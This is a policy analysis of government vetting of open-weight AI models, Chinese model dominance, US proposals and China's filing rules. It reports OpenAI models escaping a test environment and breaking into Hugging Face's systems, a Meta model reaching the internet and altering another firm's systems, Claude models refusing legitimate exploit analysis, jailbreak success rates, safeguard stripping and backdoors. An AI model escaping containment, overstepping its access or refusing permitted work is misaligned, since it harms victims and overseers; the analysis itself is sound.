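# Whether government-vetted AI model platforms can protect national security without splitting open source

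## Open-weight models and what a government-vetted platform is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained numerical parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Companies, universities and hobbyists around the world build on such models, and since 2025 Chinese developers have supplied more of the popular ones than American developers have. Some US policymakers and analysts see this as a security risk and would like developers to get their models from a vetted platform, meaning a list, download site or hosting service whose contents a government, or a body it recognises, has examined and approved. Whether such a platform could protect anyone, and how it would affect the models that developers now share across borders, depends first on what a model is and how many parties handle it before it reaches a product.

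### From developer to product

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by doing arithmetic on a very large set of stored numbers. Training on examples sets those numbers. A developer can keep the numbers on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, or publish them.

Publishing a model's weights has irreversible consequences, as NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explains. Users can alter the model in ways its developer never planned, including by removing its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor what they do or take the weights back. A download site can delete its copy, but people who hold other copies can still share them. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Users can also run the model on their own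 machines, which lets a hospital or bank keep its data private but also prevents outsiders from monitoring for misuse.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves "open-source" for models whose developers also disclose information about the training data and the code that produced the weights. Few developers do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Some models are fully open, such as one that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code. Examiners can read the source code of ordinary open-source software, but for an open-weight model they usually have only the weights and whatever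 behaviour they can provoke, with no record of what went into training.

The Chinese company Z.ai trained the model GLM-5.2 and published its weights. Developers usually publish weights on a model hub, a site where people share and download models. The American company Hugging Face runs the best-known hub, and ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart. The chipmaker Nvidia then quantized GLM-5.2, which means it rewrote the weights as less precise numbers so that the model runs faster, though it may be less accurate. Here GLM-5.2 is the base model, the model on which someone builds a product or another model, and Nvidia's version is a derivative model. Other developers make derivatives by fine-tuning (further training on new data), by merging several models into one, or by training an adapter, a small file of extra weights that loads on top of the original.

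Hugging Face soon used Nvidia's derivative to investigate an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the company's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between studying an exploit and launching one. The staff switched to Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own infrastructure to take the attack code apart. A company without the hardware would have gone to a host, a cloud or inference company that runs a model and sells access to it. If a security firm had sold the same tool, its customers would have bought an American product that contained an American derivative of a Chinese base model.

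This case shows two difficulties for vetting. First, Hugging Face ran a derivative of the file that Z.ai released, so approving the original would have left the derivative unexamined. Second, a model's nationality can be hard to determine. Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the hub's summer report.

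### How many models, and whose

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026. According to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, users created about 2 million repositories (folders that hold models, datasets or small applications) in the first ten months of the year. That is more than 6,000 a day.

No government is going to test every open model. Testing only the most popular ones would cover much of what people download, but most of those models don't worry anybody. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most downloaded models drew 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. The AI Wire notes that no model published in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. One small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers, accounted for 1.55 billion downloads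 in seven months. The new and powerful models are hard to test in time. Hugging Face estimates that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so a three-month examination will often finish after developers have moved on to other models.

Chinese models took 41% of the hub's downloads over the year the spring report covers. American models took 36.5%, according to daily.dev's summary of that report, *China is winning the open source AI race*. China's lead looks wider when only popular new models in 2025 are counted. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States on that count. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 of the main open language models, find that China overtook the United States in the summer of 2025 and that the gap has grown since.

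Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since automated build systems fetch the same small models repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once may run it a million times. Traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many hosts, provides a useful check. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter's customers are probably more price-conscious than most, so the figure may overstate the use of cheap models. But large firms are also moving toward open models. The telecoms company AT&T uses them, including some Chinese ones, for about a quarter of its AI work and expects that share to reach 80%, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*.

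Alibaba's Qwen family is the most popular base for derivative models. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its spring report. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. The count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, roughly in line with that rate. Larger published figures measure other things. The spring report's total exceeds 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen, and Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, relays Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000. The 3 billion downloads in that headline include downloads from other hubs. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.045 billion in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

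A dataset on Hugging Face lists 134,553 of these derivatives, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes and 9,564 quantized versions. The AI Wire cites 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's own team published 54 of them, and outsiders published the rest. A vetting body that approved only Alibaba's originals would have examined very little of what people run on ordinary computers.

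### Four questions about any vetting scheme

"Government-vetted" can describe very different schemes. A scheme's effects depend on who vets the models, what they examine, who must use the resulting list, and what happens to models that are not on it.

In the United States, the obvious examiner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The government could also recognise private laboratories, or set a standard and leave hubs and hosts to apply it. The examiner might check the model file for malicious code, test the model's behaviour, or check its provenance, which is the record of who made the model, from what, and who has changed it since. It might instead assess the developer and the laws the developer must obey, in which case a Chinese developer could fail however good its model was.

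The answers to the last two questions determine how far a scheme reaches and yield five levels of vetting, from mildest to most severe.

| Strength | What the government does | Who must comply | What happens to an unlisted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Tests models and publishes the findings | Nobody | It stays available, without official findings |
| Voluntary certificate | Offers a mark to models that pass | Nobody, though buyers may ask for it | It stays available, without the mark |
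| Purchasing list | Limits what public bodies may buy or use | Agencies, and perhaps their contractors | It loses government customers |
| Condition on hosts | Bars hosts from serving models that have not passed | Cloud and inference companies | People can still download it but cannot rent it from a domestic host |
| Required base model | Orders developers to build on approved models only | Every developer the rule covers | Those developers may not build on it |

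The first of these already exists. CAISI tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported that it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for comparable American models. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) cites that result and argues for two stronger steps. One is a certificate for weights, like the product-safety marks that Underwriters Laboratories awards. The other is a minimum score on standard safety tests for any model that US cloud providers distribute. Several bills in Congress and the states would limit which models public bodies may use. China's requirement that public AI services use registered models comes closest to the last row.

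The biggest jump in the table is between the purchasing list and the condition on hosts. A developer who dislikes the purchasing list or a milder scheme can ignore it and give up some customers. A condition on hosts applies even to private firms that have no dealings with the government. The milder schemes can become harder to ignore without any new law if banks, insurers or large customers begin to insist on the certificate.

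### Two security aims that pull apart

Arguments for vetting tend to conflate two aims. The first is soundness, which means making sure that the models a country's developers use do what they appear to do. The standard fear is a backdoor, hidden behaviour planted in a model that only a particular input triggers. The second aim is denial, which means keeping dangerous capabilities away from attackers who would use a model to write malware or design a weapon. Fedasiuk treats the two as separate problems, alongside a third that arises when an application sends its users' text to servers in China. Running a Chinese model's weights on one's own computer avoids the third problem but not the first two.

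A vetted list suits the first aim fairly well, at least in principle, because the people it should protect want the same thing as the government. A bank doesn't want a backdoor in its software, so it will gladly consult a list if the tests behind it are good. The list is much less suited to denial, because an attacker has no reason to consult it and can still get the weights of an unlisted model from hubs abroad or private disks. NTIA argues that policymakers should count only marginal risk, which is the risk a new open release adds beyond that from closed models, other technologies and earlier open releases. It also notes that restrictions work best on models that haven't yet been widely released. A Chinese company decides whether to release its own model, and an American list doesn't affect that decision.

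Hosts are the partial exception. NTIA points out that large models are more likely to need commercial data centres, so a rule on hosts could make them less convenient for attackers to use. Fedasiuk accepts that a ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable, but argues that American infrastructure should not help distribute models that favour malign actors, just as Amazon should not host an exploit merely because criminals can find it on a dark-web forum.

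This position is reasonable, but a test built for denial can take tools away from the people the soundness test is meant to protect. In the Hugging Face break-in, the closed models refused the investigators' requests, and GLM-5.2 did the work. A host rule that scored models on how reliably they refuse dangerous requests might well exclude a model like GLM-5.2. Hugging Face could still have run it on its own hardware, but a smaller victim that rents its models could not. A buyer also could not tell from a single "approved" stamp which of the two tests a model had passed.

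### What would count as fragmentation

The usual objection to government-vetted platforms is that they would split open source. Open source fragments when a shared pool of models, code and contributors divides into parts that no longer exchange work freely. A change in which models are most popular is not fragmentation. When Qwen overtook Meta's Llama models, the pool stayed whole because developers could still download both. Hugging Face finds that people mostly use models and datasets from their own region, but that preference is not fragmentation either. For now, the pool crosses borders. In early 2026 the most followed organisation on Hugging Face, an American site, was DeepSeek, and Qwen was fourth, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

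The clearest sign of a split would be that developers in one country could no longer lawfully obtain a model from another. This could happen through the Entity List, a US trade restriction list. According to American Action Forum, the Trump administration has considered adding Chinese AI labs to the list, which would in effect cut Americans off from those labs' technology unless they had a licence.

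Duplicate hubs are a more ambiguous sign. ModelScope already exists alongside Hugging Face, but as long as developers post the same models on both, the second hub is only another way to get them. It becomes evidence of fragmentation when models on one hub cannot appear on the other.

Licences can divide open-weight development even when anyone can download every model. Many Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them, and Hugging Face's summer report gives this as one reason the family has so many derivatives. If one side's licence barred users in certain countries, or forbade mixing with unapproved models, nobody could lawfully merge its work with the other side's.

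One sign of excluded contributors would be a hub or project turning people away because of their nationality or employer. To measure this, researchers can count derivatives that cross a border, as Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2 did.

The last sign, and the one that bears most directly on security, is that fixes don't reach all users. Fedasiuk describes a weakness, disclosed by the firm Pillar Security in July 2025, that let attackers hide malicious instructions in model files and affected 1.5 million files in common use. A fix for such a flaw has to reach every copy and conversion. If maintainers on either side of a border have stopped exchanging work, some users will keep the flaw long after others have fixed it.

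Any of these signs could appear without a ban. Fedasiuk, who favours stricter rules, concedes that every layer of compliance adds friction, which may push developers towards less regulated sites, possibly Chinese ones that do no screening. A developer who moved would leave the shared pool a little more divided and have less protection than before.

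## What has been proposed in the United States

The US government has not set up a vetted platform for open-weight models. As of December 2026, it bars civilian agencies from using one Chinese developer's products. It also has a voluntary review of advanced models, which excluded open models when officials last described it. Analysts, companies and members of Congress want to go further. The table places each measure on the scale from published test results to a required base model.

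| Measure | Strength | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review before release | None for open models | Officials previewed it in August; the text is secret |
| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Purchasing list | In force |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Purchasing list | Congress had not passed it by 19 October |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Published test results | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September |
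| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Below the scale, since nobody tests anything | Under discussion in mid-November |
| 2025 draft order on hosting | Condition on hosts | Considered, not issued |
| Fedasiuk's minimum standards | Voluntary certificate and condition on hosts | Analyst's proposal |
| Test, set standards, then restrict | Rises from published results to a condition on hosts | Analyst's proposal |
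| Market access only for tested models | Condition on hosts, extended to hubs | Commentators' proposal |
| Anthropic's call for testing | Unclear, since it leaves open what follows a failed test | Company position |
| House committees' recommendations | Published results and a purchasing list, plus a bar in critical infrastructure | Published on 20 November |

None of these proposals would make every American developer build on an approved base model. Several would exclude models by country of origin without testing them, so they are included on the scale only because of whom they would bind.

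### A federal review without open models

President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June 2026 calling for a framework for testing advanced models before release. On 4 August officials previewed the framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the government gets 30 days to review a model before its release. During that time the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. The framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. Under one clause, nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

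During cybersecurity tests, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it makes no sense to exempt the new model from testing just because anyone will be able to download it. The argument could go further, since a review before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one, which the company can still patch or withdraw after release. Nobody can recall published weights.

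Extending the review would still do little about Chinese models. American companies take part because they want the government's goodwill, and a Chinese developer has much less reason to hand over a model a month early. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, thinks the framework was never the right tool for Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model published in July 2026.

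*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. Outsiders cannot check whether they have done so. In a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page version of the framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). The secrecy also makes the review less useful to buyers, who learn nothing from a test if they see neither its criteria nor its results.

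### Measures that sort models by origin

The Department of Homeland Security took the firmest step so far when it ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already had. The department published the order, dated 24 July, in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) adds that the order covers third-party products built with DeepSeek's technology, exempts national security systems, and lets agencies request exceptions. The order is a blocklist, so it doesn't cover models from other Chinese developers. To comply, an agency must also know which base model is inside each tool it buys.

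The No Adversarial AI Act would widen the ban to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could use these models only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, and a federal council would keep a database of them, according to MeriTalk. When the bill's sponsor, Representative John Moolenaar, welcomed the DeepSeek order, he was still describing what the bill would do "if passed" (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). Fedasiuk notes that Virginia, Texas and New York already have their own bans.

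Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) has sponsored a less restrictive bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It would have the Commerce Department find out what keeps companies from adopting American open models and help remove those barriers. The department would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks to personal data, supply-chain security, accuracy, censorship and weapons-related misuse. It would then publish the findings and a comparison with American models on cost and performance, but companies would not have to act on any of this.

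The bill defines a qualified open model as one developed and released by US persons, and it excludes any model developed or released by a covered nation or an entity under its control. It isn't clear whether Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2 qualifies, since Nvidia released it but a Chinese company trained it. Including such derivatives could lead the government to promote Chinese base models under American names, while excluding them may disqualify a large share of recent American open releases.

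*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from 18 November in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim is to discourage use of these models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

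A label of this kind identifies where a model came from but not whether it is sound. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls labels meaningless without thorough public evaluations behind them. That objection holds for most customers, although a defence supplier that wants to avoid Chinese models altogether could use the label as it stands.

### Proposals that rely on assurance or tests

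The administration's strictest idea dates from 2025, when, Axios reports, officials considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. The order would have left the vetting to the hosts, with no official test they could cite afterwards.

No host could honestly give that guarantee, because no certificate can rule out a backdoor even in a mid-sized model, as Fedasiuk acknowledges. Cloud companies currently promise much less. Microsoft announced that it had tested DeepSeek's R1 before hosting it, but it now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones. If hosts had been required to cover losses from a flaw they can't test for, most would probably have dropped Chinese models, and the draft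 order would have worked much like a hosting ban.

Fedasiuk would replace the guarantee with a minimum score on standard safety tests, which a host can at least know it has met. He also suggests that the Commerce Department could treat model hubs like Hugging Face as part of the technology supply chain and require them to record where each model came from and scan files for known signs of poisoning. He wants to ban federal contractors from using models that process data on servers in, or accessible to, adversary countries. A contractor could not send code to DeepSeek's servers but could still run a DeepSeek model on its own machines. For everyone else, he proposes rules modelled on nutrition labels that would require services to disclose where they send users' data. He expects these rules to "catch the negligent, not the indifferent".

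*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a longer sequence of steps. It draws on CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which warns that Chinese models create dependence wherever they spread, even if Beijing does nothing with them. The CNAS report also proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese system's release. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks, so an assessment published that quickly would reach most of the developers who are choosing a model. When R1 was released, CAISI tested it within a week, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

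After the testing stage, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, would work with American developers to set standards for a trustworthy model. The criteria would include resistance to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) and to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They would also cover backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". NIST cannot make its standards binding, but other bodies can require them. Its guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. Cloud companies and large buyers would adopt the model standards first, and federal purchasing would follow. CAISI could test regularly on a budget of $60 million a year.

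Restrictions would come last, under the Commerce Department's ICTS rules, which let it prohibit dealings in technology linked to foreign adversaries. The plan offers two precedents. In 2024 the department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services, however well its software performed. A similar ban on Moonshot would not need test results, so it would give the company no reason to fix its models' faults. The 2025 rule on Chinese connected vehicles covered a category of technology, and an AI version could give Chinese developers that reason by using test results to decide which models and uses to restrict.

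The criteria raise a similar doubt. Only certain models could fail a test for alignment with a foreign adversary, and the plan's author expects that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting the whole standard. The concern behind the test is real, since a Chinese model gives the Communist Party's account of Tiananmen wherever it runs. But a company that summarises support calls has little need to know a model's political alignment, and a single pass mark would not separate that from the security results.

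Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, American or Chinese, open or closed, pass the same tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks before entering the US market. Regulators could withdraw a model if later testing found a flaw. CAISI might oversee a network of private auditors, as the proposed Great American AI Act provides, or the industry might set up its own regulator under government supervision. A neutral international agency could eventually take over the work. MacCarthy supports a similar rule and would enforce it through hubs and cloud companies. This would be stricter than a condition on hosts alone, because a model that failed would also be removed from American download sites.

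These tests apply equally to models from any country, but they focus on dangerous capabilities. A model that can't help design weapons could pass all three and still contain a backdoor that leaks a customer's data. To protect the companies that use a model, a market-access rule would also need to require checks of the model's file and provenance.

Anthropic has called for "requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that, together, these policies would let Western open models through and shut out Chinese ones on unproven allegations. The suspicion is understandable because Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models, but the testing requirement would apply to Anthropic's own models too. The quoted proposal leaves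 open who would run the tests and what would happen to a model that failed.

### The House investigation

In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China began investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They started with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also looked at whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

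Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. However, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly" on American models. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not have revealed their use of Chinese models.

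Anysphere's case is the most relevant to vetting. The company sold its flagship coding model, Composer 2, under its own name, but had built it on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, customers could not tell that they were using a Chinese model or check the base model against an approved list.

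The committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models are widely used and hard to track, and that companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. They also found that much of China's progress relies on capabilities taken from American models, that Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent, and that the security risks are growing. The committees did not choose the three companies as a representative sample. Bot Mutiny reviewed about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation there that any of the three had broken the law.

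The chairmen compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms firms whose cheap products spread through rural American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" them. DoorDash's evidence doesn't fit the comparison well. The company estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. Swapping model weights is much easier than replacing equipment on cell towers. The chairmen argue more convincingly that a model is harder to trace than a radio, because people can copy, adapt and rename it.

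Their 12 recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing what is running, sharing threat information, punishing illicit copying, and setting durable rules with allies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones. The government would back an American open-weight initiative, evaluate Chinese models systematically, and set a standard for recording where models come from. It would create an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, data and software inside a product. It would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the federal bar would cover agencies' own systems and have a narrow waiver process.

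The ban on federal use is a purchasing rule. The ban on use in critical infrastructure is more severe, because it would bind private companies, such as power utilities, that may sell nothing to the government. Both bans depend on a model's origin. The systematic evaluations would inform buyers, but a Chinese model that did well in them would still need a waiver before an agency could use it.

The provenance standard and the bill of materials could be the more valuable recommendations, because almost every other proposal depends on them. A DeepSeek ban that covers third-party products, a certificate for base models and a disclosure rule all fail if the seller of a product like Composer 2 doesn't reveal what it was built from. An accurate list of components would also help a company respond when researchers find a flaw in a popular base model, whichever country the model came from.

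### The distillation allegations

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when a rival sends their models huge numbers of questions, in breach of their terms, and trains on the answers. Chan, a Brookings researcher who testified to the House select committee, cites an Anthropic report that attributed large campaigns of this kind to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide where the questions came from.

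US agencies have since endorsed the general charge. Bot Mutiny, citing the House report, says that the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. They assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The best-known specific charge, made by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, is less certain. He accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in *Regulate, Don't Ban*, thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed. This doesn't undermine the advisory, which concerns a pattern across six developers, but it's a reason not to exclude a particular model on an official's word. Distillation also doesn't explain all of China's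 progress. Chan describes it as one of several ways Chinese labs make up for a shortage of computing power, along with a sustained effort at efficiency. Chinese labs also openly buy training data from American data-labelling firms, which earn about $500 million a year from these sales, according to a *Forbes* report cited by the committees.

The proposed remedies are mostly penalties. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes sending complaints to the International Trade Commission, so that someone other than the accuser would review the evidence. The Commission can block infringing imports once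 a company proves its case.

### Which dangers vetting would reduce

Supporters of restrictions usually cite several dangers together, and a test that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

Vetting is most useful against sabotage and hidden flaws. The security firm CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that it was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Programmers can be warned about this whether or not DeepSeek intended it, and a government laboratory could run similar tests on other models. A deliberate backdoor with a secret trigger is much harder to find. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists backdoors among the things evaluators can measure, but Fedasiuk considers them nearly impossible to detect without knowing what to look for. If he is right, a certificate would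 offer the least protection against the most alarming form of sabotage.

The risk of data collection depends mainly on where a model runs. One request to DeepSeek's own service can send up to 100,000 words of a company's code and documents to China. The House committees accept that running the weights on American servers substantially reduces this risk. Rules about servers, like Fedasiuk's for contractors, address it more directly than any test of the model.

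Vetting does much less to prevent misuse. The House committees report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its safeguards initially refused about 95% of harmful requests, but testers reduced that rate to between 3% and 6% at an estimated cost of $4,400. Even if the original model passed a refusal test, attackers could therefore use a version with weakened safeguards. The chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker broke into South Korean banks in September and October using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American rule could have affected those attacks only if the attacker had rented the model from an American host.

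Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the Entity List. The listing restricts exports to the company, but it did not stop Nvidia from adapting Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model or Hugging Face from running it.

Safety tests do not measure price or licence terms, which determine economic dependence. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot first. Vetting could even increase the dependence it is supposed to reduce, because a Chinese model that passed a fair American test would give cautious companies that had avoided it an official reason to adopt it. Advocates who care mainly about sabotage should welcome that result, but those who care mainly about market share will not.

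Copying is the problem that safety tests are least able to detect, because a model trained on stolen outputs may be as safe for its users as an original one, or safer. A provenance standard could require developers to declare their training data, but a developer that used fake accounts to collect the data is unlikely to admit it.

### The case for competing or testing

Many American technology companies oppose broad restrictions, and 179 AI firms signed a letter against them in July. They argue that a ban would mostly affect law-abiding users. Fedasiuk agrees, adding that a ban broad enough to matter would cover thousands of derivative models made by developers with no link to China's security services.

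MacCarthy disputes the claim that enforcement is hopeless. He argues that a dangerous model must come from a site like Hugging Face or run on a cloud like Amazon's, that American law can reach both, and that governments ban guns even though some criminals still get them. He is right about ordinary companies, which would stop using a banned model at once, but too optimistic about attackers, who can get copies from foreign hubs and share them for free, which they can't do with guns. To address foreign supply, he proposes cooperating with China on a few shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if entry to its market depended on passing the tests.

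The other alternative is to offer better American models. Restrictions at home do not make American models cheaper for a developer in Nairobi or Jakarta, and Fedasiuk argues that people will choose Llama over Qwen only if it is the better product. The House chairmen largely agree. They ask the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines already publish such models, but in October the three most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

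Competition addresses dependence better than vetting does, and it leaves developers free to use any model they like. But competition alone does not make models safer, because attackers can also strip the safeguards from an American open model, and an American developer can unknowingly train on poisoned data.

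## China's rule that services use registered models

China comes closer than any other country to requiring developers to build on approved models. Since 2023, companies have had to file chatbots and similar public services with the government. In 2024, an official document added that a service built on another company's model had to use one that had also been filed.

China's registration system is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven Chinese agencies issued in July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. Services must file if they have "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Those terms are vague, but they usually cover a chatbot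 that anyone can use. A company that uses a model only for its own internal work doesn't have to file it.

### A clause that came and went

In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Under one clause, a provider that relies on a third party's foundation model "shall use a foundation model that has been filed". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as setting the standard for the security assessment that the interim measures require.

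Because the rule uses the word "shall", failing to meet it lowers the overall assessment result from "fully met" to "partially met". Clauses with "should" are recommendations and don't affect the result. A provider could still explain that it had achieved the same safety by other means, so on paper an unfiled base model did not automatically lead to rejection.

The clause is missing from the national standard that followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps most of the earlier document's tests. Its only recommendation on base models is that services tell the public which one they use, and assessors treat this as optional. It gives no reason for the change.

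Developers still have a strong incentive to use filed models. An application that directly calls a filed model, through a programming interface or otherwise, needs only a lighter registration with the regulator's local branch, an option that isn't available to applications that call unfiled models. A company that fine-tunes downloaded Qwen weights no longer uses exactly what Alibaba filed, so it probably needs its own filing. If so, China examines some derivatives that a list of approved originals wouldn't cover.

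### From self-assessment to a filing number

The provider applies through its local cyberspace office and submits a safety assessment, which it can carry out itself or commission from an outside firm. If it does the assessment itself, TC260-003 says its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part must sign the report. The main tests have numerical pass marks, and the 2025 standard keeps all the ones listed below.

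| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to questions that probe for risks | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
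| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The provider builds the question banks and has to update the ones for risky content and refusals at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspect keywords, which it updates weekly. The provider could choose easy questions, so the value of the tests depends largely on how closely officials check the results.

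Beijing city officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing has about 30% of the country's filed models, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), and provinces that have handled fewer filings may well be slower. Even two months is longer than interest in a new open model usually lasts.

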